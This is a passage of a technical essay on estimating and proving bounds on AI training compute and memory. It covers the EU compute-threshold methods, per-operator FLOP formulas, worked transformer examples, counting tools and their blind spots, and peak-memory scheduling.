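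The last row of the table reflects the margin of error. Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission also expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. One reason for the margin is that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so it may have to make the estimate before training is finished.

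Every operation counts the same, whatever its number format, even though chips work faster with shorter numbers. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak speed, so H doubles in the hardware formula. If utilisation stays the same, the job takes half as long, so L halves and C doesn't change. C doesn't change in the architecture formula either, since the format affects neither P nor D.

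### How good the estimates are

Model H's published description gives the GPU hours but not the utilisation, so the estimate of its training compute depends on the Commission's assumption of 50%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. At 20%, Model H's training would have taken 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, and at 60% it would have taken 7.9 × 10²³. The lower figure is well outside the 30% margin, which covers only utilisations from 35% to 65%.

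But this uncertainty does not change how the law treats Model H, because every figure in the range is above 10²³ and far below 10²⁵. Model A's whole range is below 10²³, though only just, since its upper end is 9.8 × 10²². The best argument for estimates is that a regulator usually needs to know only which side of a threshold a model is on, and most models are not close to the threshold.

The margin matters only for models near the threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ leaves it uncertain whether the model crossed. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest models would pass through this range in about five months.

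The threshold is itself a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and Erben and colleagues say that the link between capabilities and the compute used in the main phase of training has weakened. They recommend raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶. An error of 30% in the count seems tolerable when experts would set the threshold ten times higher than the law does.

Each of the Commission's methods has its own strengths:

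| | Hardware method | Architecture method |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Chips, hours, peak speed, utilisation | Active parameters, training tokens |
| Confidentiality | Usually less sensitive | Often a trade secret |
| Unusual training techniques | Included automatically | Each phase needs its own formula |
| Separating one technique from another | Not possible on shared chips | Possible |
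| Use before training | Requires a forecast of utilisation | Works if training goes to plan |

Erben and colleagues mostly prefer the hardware method because it is simple and reveals little about how a company trains its models. It is harder to use at scale, since some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they would accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Providers also can't use it for chips they don't control, for example when they generate training data with another company's model.

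If a chip uses different number formats for different programs, it isn't clear which peak speed to use. Erben and colleagues suggest the peak for the shortest format. The resulting estimate is more like an upper bound and may overstate the total, but they accept that because the purpose is to assess risk.

The short formula used in the architecture method ignores the part of the work that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on sequences of 131,000. For that run, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

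The guidelines' test for when the short formula is safe seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. For a context of 131,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, and the smallest model in the annex has 600 million parameters, so practically every language model passes. The 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite applies this test to the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. Widths are typically in the thousands, so a model can fail that version of the test.

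When both methods are available, their estimates tend to agree roughly. For 23 models in a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. The gap can reach a factor of 2 when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. Two estimates can both be within 30% of the truth only if the larger is at most 1.86 (1.3 ÷ 0.7) times the smaller, so a twofold gap means that at least one falls outside the Commission's 30% margin.

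Erben and colleagues would have providers report both figures and then take the harmonic mean, an average that leans toward the smaller number. This could matter near the threshold. If one method gives 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and the other 1.4 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above it. A regulator who wanted to catch every model over the threshold would use the larger estimate.

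Comparing the two figures can also expose careless reporting. A gap of more than tenfold would count as evidence of non-compliance. But Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison can't reliably detect fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both formulas. Records from cloud companies would help when the provider rents its chips from them, although it could split the work between several companies.

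### What estimation concedes to proof

Erben and colleagues stress that both methods give "only an approximation" of the true amount of compute, because drivers, compilers and chip instructions all affect what the hardware does. The same factors affect how the chip runs the graph, so an exact count on the graph may be no more useful than a good estimate.

Still, setting U to 1 turns the hardware formula into an upper bound, because no chip can exceed its true peak speed. The bound holds if the GPU hours and the peak speed are correct. For Model H it is 1.32 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Even if the developer had used a number format with twice the peak speed, it would be 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold. Anyone who trusts the GPU hours can therefore show that Model H is below the threshold without guessing its utilisation. The bound is looser than the estimate, and is twice as large if utilisation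 is 50%.

This simple bound is too loose for a model whose estimate is, say, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at 50% utilisation, because the bound would be 1.6 × 10²⁵. Showing that such a model stays below the limit requires a tighter bound or a trustworthy measurement. Forecasting compute with 6PD is also a form of static analysis, since it counts operations on a simplified graph, and its accuracy depends on the developer following the plan.

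### Where the approaches disagree

All three approaches work for a job as small and regular as the digit network. Larger and less regular jobs raise the following questions:

- How much does an exact count of a fixed graph add, if a formula as short as 6PD already comes within about 6% for a model like Llama 3.1 405B?
- Can anyone prove a useful bound on peak memory? The FLOP log and the Commission's formulas don't cover memory at all.
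- When the size of a tensor is unknown until the run, a proof has to allow for the largest permitted size. Is the resulting bound still tight enough to use?
- A log can count the passes of a loop whose length depends on the data, but a proof needs a limit on them in advance. Where would that limit come from, and would developers accept it?
- Some models use only a few of their parameters for each token. Can a proof establish how many, or must it count them all?
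- How far does the work a chip executes differ from the work in the graph, and do hardware counters record it accurately?
- A developer may train one model in many separate jobs, and the law counts some of that computation but not all of it. Can bounds on single jobs add up to a figure that settles whether the model has crossed a legal threshold?

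## Counting operations and parameters in a fixed graph

In a fixed graph, every tensor has a known size and the same operators run regardless of the data, so a formula for each operator gives an exact count. The total is a sound bound only if every operator has a formula, which common counting tools don't require.

### A formula for each operator

*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani et al., 2026) gives a single rule for counting multiply-accumulates in operators that multiply pairs of numbers and sum the products. The count is the product of the sizes of all dimensions that appear in the inputs or the output, with each shared dimension included once. Multiplying an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix therefore takes mkn multiply-accumulates.

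Convolution and attention follow the same rule. A convolution slides a small filter over an image and takes a weighted sum at each position. Attention lets each token in a text use information from the others. It compares all s tokens with one another, then computes a weighted average of s vectors for each token. If each vector has d numbers, each of these two steps takes 2s²d FLOPs.

| Operator | Forward FLOPs |
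|---|---|
| Matrix product, m × k by k × n | 2mkn |
| Convolution | 2 × images × output positions × filter positions × input channels × output channels |
| Attention, without its weight matrices | 4s²d |
| Addition, ReLU and most other elementwise operators | 1 per entry of the result |
| Sum, mean or maximum | 1 per entry of the input |
| Softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1 | 3 per entry |
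| Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector | 6 per entry |

The last four rows come from yobx's *Computation Cost Inference*, which documents a FLOP estimator for models in the ONNX exchange format. Counting conventions differ more for these small operators than for matrix products. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) counts a comparison of two numbers as zero operations, while yobx counts it as one. Both count an exponential as one operation, but AIcrowd's Flopscope counts it as 16.

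A parameter count can't substitute for an operation count, as convolutions illustrate. A convolution that applies sixteen 3 × 3 filters to the 32 digit images, with results the same size as the images, has only 144 weights but takes 7,225,344 FLOPs, because every weight is used at all 784 positions of every image. The first layer of the digit network has nearly 2,800 times as many weights but takes only 3.6 times as many FLOPs. The formula for convolution slightly overcounts here, since about 5% of the multiplications involve the zeros that pad the edges of the image, but the result is still a valid upper bound. The same doubt about padding appears in a comment in PyTorch's source code.

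### The backward pass

Take a layer that computes Y = XW, and write dY for the gradient of the error with respect to Y (how much the error changes with each entry of Y). The backward pass needs two more matrix products:

- dW = Xᵀ · dY, which says how to change the weights.
- dX = dY · Wᵀ, which passes the gradient on to the layer before.

Both products have the same three dimensions as the original one, so each takes 2mkn FLOPs. The backward pass therefore takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, and a training step takes three times as many. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (Utpala, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses this factor of three for all its training runs.

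For example, tripling the forward count overstates a training step of the digit network by 49%. The first layer accounts for almost all the computation, and training can skip dX there because nobody needs a gradient for the input images. The backward pass therefore takes 26,345,472 FLOPs, barely more than the forward pass.

Tripling the forward count can underestimate the operations in attention. PyTorch's formula for the backward pass of its fused attention operators includes five matrix products, compared with two in the forward pass. Four compute gradients, and the fifth recomputes the attention scores, which the forward pass doesn't store. Tripling gives a good estimate, but neither an upper nor a lower bound. An exact count has to start from the graph of the backward pass.

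### The example transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, so a transformer is a better test than the digit network. The one used here has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 16,384, a context of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token.

The model looks up each token in a table with one row of 4,096 numbers per vocabulary entry. In each layer, three 4,096 × 4,096 matrices prepare the vectors for attention, and a fourth transforms the result. A feed-forward block then expands each vector to 16,384 numbers, applies an elementwise function and shrinks it back to 4,096. After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by the same vocabulary table (the embeddings are "tied") to score every possible next token. The model has no biases.

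| Part | Parameters | Forward FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up tokens | 131,072,000 | 0 |
| Attention matrices, 32 layers | 2,147,483,648 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Attention scores and averages, 32 layers | 0 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Feed-forward matrices, 32 layers | 4,294,967,296 | 8,589,934,592 |
| Scoring the next token | (same table) | 262,144,000 |
| Total | 6,573,522,944 | 14,220,787,712 |

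The model has 6.57 billion parameters and takes about 14.2 billion FLOPs per token in the forward pass. Both figures include only matrix products. The FLOP count includes attention between all pairs of tokens, although a language model does not use the scores for later tokens. If normalisation has learned scales, they add 266,240 parameters, or 0.004%.

Training on 2 trillion tokens takes 976,562,500 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At three times the forward count, training uses 42.7 billion FLOPs per token and 8.53 × 10²² FLOPs in total. The fused attention operators would raise the total to 8.64 × 10²² because they add a matrix product to the backward pass.

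The operators missing from the table account for little of the arithmetic. Assuming 32 attention heads and yobx's rates, softmax, normalisation, additions and the rest take about 11 million FLOPs per token, or 0.08% of the total. At 16 FLOPs per exponential, they would take 0.3%. Updating the parameters after each step, at 20 operations per parameter spread over a batch of 4 million tokens, would add less than a millionth.

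Still, the total in the table is a little too low. It omits 11 million FLOPs per token from the small operators, while rounding mn(2k − 1) up to 2mkn overcounts by only about 3.4 million. A sound upper bound must include the small operators, but the estimate for them can be loose, since even multiplying their usual FLOP count by ten would raise the total by less than 1%.

### Where 6PD comes from and when it fails

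The Commission's short formula, 6PD, follows from the same rules. It counts one multiply-accumulate per parameter per token in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

For the example transformer, 6PD gives 7.89 × 10²² FLOPs, which is 7.6% below the full count. The whole gap comes from attention scores and averages, which 6PD omits because they are products of two computed tensors and involve no parameters. Everything else matches exactly, because the model uses the vocabulary table once for a lookup, which takes no arithmetic, and once for a matrix product.

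That match is partly luck. With separate tables for input and output, the model would do the same arithmetic but have 6.70 billion parameters, and 6PD would rise to 8.05 × 10²². The estimate would be closer to the true count, but only because it would wrongly count 6 FLOPs per token for each number in a lookup table.

The error from leaving out attention grows with context length. Excluding the vocabulary, attention takes 4sd FLOPs per token in each layer and the weight matrices take 24d², so the ratio is s/(6d), or one twelfth in the example. Llama 3.1 405B is four times as wide, so 6PD has a similar error there with sequences four times as long. If the example transformer trained on contexts of more than about 7,500 tokens, the full count would exceed 6PD by more than the Commission's 30% margin. For a program that skips the scores for later tokens, this threshold would be about 15,000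 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, 6PD would give only 16% of the full count.

For a small model, the short formula's total error can be small because larger errors partly cancel. Utpala and colleagues train a model of 170 million parameters that writes text by repeatedly correcting a noisy draft. Their full count for one training sequence is 1,112 billion FLOPs, and the short formula gives 1,042 billion, about 6% less. The formula misses about 116 billion FLOPs of attention. It also adds about 46 billion extra FLOPs for parameters that process the noise level, because it counts them at every token although the model uses them once per sequence.

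How the vocabulary is counted makes an even bigger difference to that model. Utpala and colleagues describe two conventions from research on scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary out in 2020, which would give 638 billion FLOPs. The 2022 Chinchilla paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues counted it at both the input and the output, as if the input lookup were a matrix product, which gives the 1,112 billion, 1.7 times as much. For the example transformer, the two conventions give 8.38 × 10²² and 8.69 × 10²² FLOPs, so the choice hardly matters for a model of this size.

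I think 6PD is good enough for a dense model that trains all its weights on short contexts. But it can be too high or too low, so adding a safety margin does not prove a bound. For a mixture-of-experts model, P also has to be the number of parameters the model uses per token, which is harder to establish than the total.

### How FLOP counters work

PyTorch's counter, FlopCounterMode, intercepts each operator as the program runs. It looks up the operator's formula in a table, applies it to the tensor shapes and adds the result to a total. *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, the forum post that introduced the design, describes a 130-line Python implementation that can also count the backward pass. Another user soon noticed that it was reporting multiply-accumulates rather than FLOPs, and doubling the figures brought them into line with XLA's counter.

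An older copy of PyTorch's source code has formulas for counting the operations in 15 operators, all of them matrix products, convolutions, forms of attention or their backward passes. The formula for a matrix product with a bias leaves out the bias. Any other operator counts as zero, without a warning.

PyTorch's development version is stricter and by default won't run certain composite operators that have no formula. If the user chooses to skip them instead, it prints a warning, and the user can then request a list of the operators it didn't count. Ordinary operators without a formula still run and count as zero under either setting.

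Other tools have similar gaps. Huang and colleagues tried two, Meta's fvcore and ptflops, on the 270 programs in KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU code. The programs range from single operators to full models.

| Result | fvcore | ptflops |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero count | 202 | 228 |
| Zero | 46 | 39 |
| Failed to run | 22 | 3 |

Both counters return zero for elementwise operators. For someone checking a limit, a crash is better than a zero, because a program that crashes the counter doesn't get a certificate.

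SOLAR, Huang and colleagues' own tool, handles all 270 programs. It uses a language model to translate each program into simple loops, checks that the translation produces the same output, and then counts the operations in the loops with fixed rules. Huang and colleagues say that a wrong translation can pass if the test inputs don't expose the difference. SOLAR also assigns no arithmetic to operators that it classes as moving data. If this makes the count too low, SOLAR's lower bound on the program's running time is still valid, but the count can't serve as an upper bound on compute.

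Custom kernels are even harder to count. Developers often write their own GPU code in Triton, a language for kernels, and a counter that works on operators can't measure the arithmetic inside them. Hoover and colleagues had this problem with a program that solves Sudoku puzzles through a search. Its search steps were Triton kernels, "invisible to the counter", so the team counted the operations by hand, line by line, and got about 2 billion FLOPs per puzzle. The counter alone would have left out the search and made an efficient method appear to need almost no compute.

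### Operators without a formula

An unknown operator may take any number of FLOPs. If a graph contains one, the sum over the other operators is a lower bound on the graph's total FLOPs, and there is no upper bound. A total that counts the unknown operator as zero therefore can't be used as an upper bound.

Suppose the developer of the example transformer writes the feed-forward block as a custom kernel to make it run faster. A counter that assigns zero FLOPs to unknown operators will then report 3.38 × 10²² FLOPs for training, when the actual figure is 8.53 × 10²². The job would appear to be within a limit of 5 × 10²² FLOPs. If the developer put the whole model into one kernel, the count would be zero and the job would appear to be within any limit.

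yobx handles this better than most, because its estimator returns "None" for an operator it doesn't know, which is different from zero. Then the example in its documentation adds up the results with an instruction that replaces every None with 0. A careful distinction in the tool disappears in one line of the user's code. For a proof, the checker has to stop at the first operator without a formula and reject the graph.

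After a rejection, the developer can break the operator down into ones that have formulas, which PyTorch's counter does automatically where it can. The developer can also supply a formula with a proof that the kernel never exceeds it, the kind of result RaCUDA produces for GPU code. A formula alone isn't enough, because PyTorch lets any user register one, and the example in its documentation returns 0. If neither option works, the chips' peak speed and running time still give a loose bound.

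### Counting parameters

A parameter count needs no formulas. The difficulty is deciding which tensors to include.

Tied weights are simple to count when the graph keeps them as one tensor that feeds two operators, which gives 6.57 billion parameters for the example transformer. Some software writes a second copy when it exports the graph, which raises the count to 6.70 billion. That is still a sound upper bound, but the shapes alone are not enough to tell that the two tensors are identical.

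The same applies to layers that a model reuses. Utpala and colleagues repeat two of their model's 12 blocks up to 12 times, so up to 34 blocks run with the parameters of 12. The extra passes roughly double the FLOPs. If the example transformer had 16 layers and ran each of them twice, it would take the same 8.53 × 10²² FLOPs to train but have only 3.35 billion parameters. The short formula would give 4.02 × 10²², less than half the true figure. An analyst can prove both the operation count and the parameter count from a graph that includes every pass. If the compiled program keeps the repetition as a loop, the analyst can still prove the parameter count, but needs a limit on the number of passes to bound the operation count.

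Frozen weights are weights that a training job uses but doesn't change. The graph of a training step shows which tensors receive an update, so it proves how many parameters the job trains. The graph of the finished model at inference contains no updates, so it can't show which weights were frozen.

Developers usually freeze weights to train an adapter, a small addition to a large matrix. A typical adapter consists of a 4,096 × 16 matrix followed by a 16 × 4,096 one, and the model adds its output to that of the frozen matrix. With one adapter for each attention matrix, the example transformer has 16.8 million trainable parameters, or 0.26% of the original number. Compute falls much less, to about 29.5 billion FLOPs per token, or 69% of the compute for training all the weights. Training no longer needs dW for the frozen matrices, but it still needs dX to reach the adapters in earlier layers.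 Using only the trainable parameters in 6PD would underestimate the compute by a factor of almost 300, while using all the parameters would overestimate it by about a third. A rule based on parameter count therefore has to specify whether it means trainable parameters or all the parameters the model uses.

Quantised weights use fewer bits, and software often packs several of them into one larger integer. If eight 4-bit weights share a 32-bit integer, the tensors of the example transformer have only 0.82 billion entries. The checker can prove from the graph that the weights take up about 3.3 GB, but to count them it also has to know how the program unpacks them. Without that, the only safe assumption is one weight per bit, which gives an upper bound of 26 billion weights.

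Stored constants can make a parameter count too low. When a developer exports a finished model, the software may write its weights into the graph as constants, and a count of tensors labelled as parameters would then find none. In JAX, the weights usually enter as inputs, just like the data. SOLAR's format lets a tensor carry the label "weight", but a language model writes the label, and a wrong label wouldn't change the output that SOLAR checks. It is safer to count every stored number, plus every input that the developer can't show to be data. This also counts numbers that aren't parameters, such as a fixed table that encodes each token's position, so the result is an upper bound.

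The shapes in a graph also give only an upper limit on how many parameters do anything. The Sudoku program that Hoover and colleagues trained has 263,169 trainable parameters, but only about 7,700 of them are nonzero after training. In a working version with weights set by hand, every nonzero weight has the same value.

### The cost of a graph and the cost of a function

Everything so far concerns the cost of a particular graph. Another graph may compute the same function with much less work.

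The order of multiplication can change the number of FLOPs. In an adapter, multiplying a token's vector by the two small matrices in turn takes 262,144 FLOPs. If the small matrices are first multiplied together into a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, applying that matrix to the vector takes 33.6 million FLOPs, 128 times as many, for the same result. Some FLOP counters search for a good order. AIcrowd's Flopscope splits a product of several tensors into steps with two tensors each and looks for the sequence that takes the fewest FLOPs. Huang and colleagues found that reordering the products in the attention mechanism of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek halved the mechanism's FLOPs.

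A single matrix product can take fewer than 2mkn FLOPs. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two matrices, each cut into four blocks, with seven block products instead of eight, plus some extra additions. Applying his method once to every weight matrix of the example transformer would cut its training compute to about 7.55 × 10²² FLOPs, less than the 7.89 × 10²² given by 6PD. So 6PD isn't a lower bound on this model's training compute either.

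Strassen's method can also multiply the blocks, and the blocks within them, down to single numbers. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this takes 13.8 billion multiplications instead of 68.7 billion. It also takes more additions, so the total number of operations falls by only about 30%.

For large n, the number of operations grows as n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81, compared with n³ for the ordinary method. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. By 2024, researchers had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371, and many expected its true value to be 2.

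AI settled the question in 2026, when OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4 and in November that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the lower bound surprised him more, because he had expected any proof that ω is above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. OpenAI's original argument for the upper bound didn't construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives one that multiplies integer matrices block by block, much as Strassen's does, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives another.

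None of this will reduce the compute needed for training any time soon. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows for ever larger matrices, and Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, expects no change to practical computing. But the November paper also gives a lower bound for matrices of a specific size. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used. (The computer-checked proof covers the exponent but not this constant.) For n = 4,096, the bound is about 67 million, and the ordinary method uses 1,024 times as many multiplications.

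This gap matters to an inspector who wants to prove that a developer used more compute than it admits. The inspector can't prove this from the count of 2mkn, because a more efficient program may have done the same job with less compute, and the proven minimum is far too low to help. An upper bound avoids this problem because it applies to the graph the developer declared, and a more efficient method would only put the compute used further below the bound.

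A limit must define which operations it counts. If it counts the operations the chip performs, a developer who uses Strassen's method once per matrix product can train the example transformer on about 13% more tokens under the same limit. A rule that counts 2mkn operations for every matrix product, whatever the method, removes that advantage, but the official count then includes operations the chip didn't perform.

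## Peak memory and recomputation

The schedule, the order in which a fixed graph's operators run, affects the graph's peak memory but not its total operation count.

A tensor is live from the start of the operator that creates it to the end of the last operator that uses it. The peak is the largest total size of live tensors at any step t:

peak = max over t of (sum of the sizes of all tensors live at t)

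Suppose an input x uses 1 unit of memory and feeds two branches. Branch A turns x into a 10-unit tensor a₁, then reduces a₁ to a 1-unit tensor a₂. Branch B turns x into a 6-unit tensor b₁, then b₁ into a 5-unit tensor b₂. A final operator combines a₂ and b₂ into a 1-unit result.

| Step | Live, if A runs first | Units | Live, if B runs first | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, a₁ | 11 | x, b₁ | 7 |
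| 2 | x, a₁, a₂ | 12 | x, b₁, b₂ | 12 |
| 3 | x, a₂, b₁ | 8 | x, b₂, a₁ | 16 |
| 4 | a₂, b₁, b₂ | 12 | b₂, a₁, a₂ | 16 |
| 5 | a₂, b₂, result | 7 | a₂, b₂, result | 7 |

The peak is 12 units in one order and 16 in the other, although both orders do the same arithmetic and produce the same result. Switching back and forth between the branches raises the peak to 17 or 21. No order needs less than 12, because while the program computes b₂, it must hold b₁ and b₂, which take up 11 units, as well as either x or a tensor from branch A.

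The tensors total 24 units, which is a sound bound for every order but twice what the best order needs.

### Finding a good schedule and checking one

Computer scientists model this problem as a pebble game on a graph. A pebble on a node means the node's result is in memory. A player may put a pebble on a node only if all the nodes that feed it have pebbles, and may remove a pebble at any time. The aim is to reach the outputs using as few pebbles at once as possible. The game covers the special case in which all tensors have the same size, so the general problem is at least as hard.

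*Complete Register Allocation Problems* (Sethi, 1973) proved that several versions of the pebble game are NP-complete. One is the problem of deciding whether a given number of pebbles is enough when the program computes each node only once. Unless P = NP, no method can decide this quickly for every graph.

Allowing the program to discard a result and compute it again makes the problem harder still. John Gilbert, Thomas Lengauer and Robert Tarjan proved this version PSPACE-complete in *The pebbling problem is complete in polynomial space* (1979), which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. On some graphs, using one fewer pebble, meaning one fewer stored result, makes the number of steps grow exponentially, so even writing down the schedule that needs the least memory could take far too long.

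The execution order with the lowest peak memory is easier to find for some common graph shapes. Ten separate two-step branches can run in about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ different orders, but the best one can be found without trying them all. Joseph Liu (1987), in *An Application of Generalized Tree Pebbling to Sparse Matrix Factorization*, gives an efficient method for finding the best order when the graph is a tree.

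An inspector only needs the schedule that the developer will use, even if a better one exists. If the developer declares each step, including when the program frees each tensor, a checker can go through the list once. At each step it confirms that the operator's inputs are in memory, adds the size of the new tensor, compares the total with the limit, and subtracts whatever the program frees. Sending the schedule as a certificate is useful even for a graph without loops, because the checker then doesn't have to search for one, which may be hard.

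The hardness results matter more to someone who wants to prove that a job could not have run in less memory. Even then, a useful lower bound may not require finding the best schedule. Kwasniewski, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2021), in *Pebbles, Graphs, and a Pinch of Combinatorics*, derive lower bounds on how much data a program must move between a small fast memory and a large slow one. They divide any schedule into stretches with equal numbers of transfers, then bound how much computation one stretch can do with the data available to it. The bounds hold even if the program recomputes results.

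Multiplying two n × n matrices with a fast memory that holds S numbers requires at least about 2n³/√S transfers. This bound follows because a stretch of the program that can reach X numbers completes at most (X/3)^(3/2) multiply-accumulates and needs at least X − S transfers, with X set to 3S. With n = 4,096 and room for about a million numbers in fast memory, the program has to move at least 134 million numbers, although the three matrices contain only 50 million.

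### Memory for training the example transformer

Training needs much more memory than the parameters alone. Adam, the usual method for updating parameters, keeps two running averages for each one. Training typically uses 16-bit weights for the matrix products and a 32-bit copy for the updates. For the example transformer's 6.57 billion parameters, this comes to about 105 GB:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total, GB |
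|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 13.1 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 13.1 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 26.3 |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 26.3 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 26.3 |
| Total | 16 | 105 |

Training entirely in 32-bit numbers also takes 16 bytes per parameter, because it needs no second copy of the weights. Either way, the total is more than the 80 GB on an NVIDIA H100.

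The forward pass also has to save intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. With fused attention and 16-bit numbers, each layer of the example saves the equivalent of 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each token:

- the inputs and results of two normalisations (4 vectors)
- the three vectors that enter attention, and attention's output (4)
- the expanded feed-forward vector before and after its elementwise function, each four times the normal width (8)

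For 32 layers and 2,048 tokens, the stored activations take 8.6 GB per sequence. Storing the attention weights for all pairs of tokens, with 32 attention heads, would take another 8.6 GB. Fused attention avoids storing those weights, but eight sequences at once would still take 69 GB.

The gradients and activations need not all be in memory at the same time, so the peak can be lower than 105 GB plus the activations. Shi and colleagues found that moving one line of a training program, the call that clears the old gradients, noticeably changed how much memory PyTorch reserved.

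When the example transformer trains on one sequence at a time, its peak memory depends on when the program clears the old gradients, which a graph of the model's operators would not show. If the program clears them at the start of each step, it holds about 101 GB at the end of the forward pass and peaks at about 105 GB during the backward pass, which frees activations as it creates gradients. If it clears them only just before the backward pass, they are still in memory when the forward pass ends, and the peak is 114 GB.

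### What the graph leaves out

A model of this size has to be split, or sharded, over several chips, so a memory bound has to be per chip. ZeRO, a method from the training library DeepSpeed, can split the weights, gradients and optimiser state between chips. Over eight chips, the 105 GB becomes 13.1 GB per chip. But each chip must then collect a layer's complete weights before using them, which takes a communication buffer of at least 0.4 GB. If each chip instead keeps all the 16-bit weights and splits only the rest with the others, it holds 24.7 GB.

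The allocator, the software that hands out memory, also adds overhead. According to Shi and colleagues, PyTorch's allocator rounds each request up, for example to a multiple of 512 bytes. It also keeps spare memory in reserve, but the job runs out of memory only if a request still fails after the allocator has returned that reserve to the GPU.

An allocation can also fail when enough memory is free, because a tensor needs a single unbroken block. The two-branch graph can fail this way on a chip with exactly 12 units, even in the better order. Suppose x occupies unit 1, a₁ units 2 to 11, and a₂ unit 12. After the program frees a₁, the allocator puts b₁ in units 2 to 7. The program then frees x, which leaves unit 1 and units 8 to 11 empty. The next tensor, b₂, needs five units, but the five free units aren't contiguous. If the allocator had put b₁ in units 6 to 11, b₂ would have fitted in units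 1 to 5.

This problem is called fragmentation. To rule it out, the developer can declare an address for every tensor as well as the order of the steps, and the checker can confirm that no two live tensors overlap. PyTorch chooses addresses during the run, but its allocator follows deterministic rules, so a checker that knows every request the program will make could simulate it.

Some memory requests don't appear in the graph. Kernels often need temporary workspace, and the software that runs the GPU also uses memory. *RPEG* (2026), which describes a system for training reasoning models, puts the software's memory use at roughly 2 to 3 GB per GPU. The paper's memory model leaves this out and includes a safety margin instead.

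### Compilers that check memory in advance

Some compilers check memory before a run. According to OpenXLA's *Error 1000*, the XLA compiler for Google's TPUs adds up its planned allocations and refuses to compile a program that doesn't fit. The sum includes the program's inputs and outputs, temporary tensors, constants, machine code and space for the runtime system. In one sample error message, planned use is 49.34 GB on a chip with 32 GB. According to AWS's *NCC_EOOM001*, the compiler for Amazon's AI chips makes a similar check, which also counts workspace.

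These checks are possible because the compiler decides the schedule and the layout of every tensor, so it can account for padding, which a count of tensor entries would miss. On TPUs, XLA typically rounds the last dimension of a tensor up to a multiple of 128 and the one before it to a multiple of 8. The second weight matrix of the digit network, which is 512 × 10, would take as much space as a 512 × 128 matrix. The dimensions of the example transformer are already multiples of 128, so its large tensors need no padding.

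A program that passes the check can still fail on the chip. OpenXLA's *Error 0101* explains that a compiled program may not load because other data has left no free block large enough for it. The runtime may also remove a loaded program to make room for new data, and that program may then fail to reload. The compiler's figure covers only one program, so a bound for the whole job must also include everything else on the chip.

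Compilers like these, which engineers rely on every day, come close to proving a memory limit, but they don't provide a certificate that an outsider could check without trusting the compiler.

### How accurate memory estimates are

Most other tools estimate peak memory. DNNMem, a tool from 2020, analyses the computation graph and simulates a simple allocator. Its code isn't public, so Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from its description to compare it with their own tool, xMem.

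xMem starts from a run instead of a graph. It executes the first three training steps on an ordinary processor and records when the program creates and frees each block of memory. It then adjusts those times to match a GPU, for example by keeping gradients until the program clears them, and replays the sequence through a simulated allocator. An estimate takes 26 seconds on average. The tests covered 5,209 runs with 25 models, all on single GPUs.

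Other tools predict memory for jobs that run on many chips. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests Calculon, which calculates memory from formulas. *GPU Memory Prediction for Multimodal Model Training* (2025) tests a predictor for models that handle both images and text. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Jia, Xi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses PrismLLM, a system that runs the real training program on a few GPUs and imitates the messages that the other GPUs would send.

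| Tool | Tested on | Error in peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| DNNMem | 22 models on small GPUs | Often 10–30% |
| DNNMem | Three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters | 37–52% |
| xMem | The same 22 models | Median of 3–4% |
| xMem | The same three larger models | 1–9% |
| Calculon, fitted to measurements | Two models on eight chips | 13–16% |
| RPEG's memory model | Text generation, inference and training | 15.1% |
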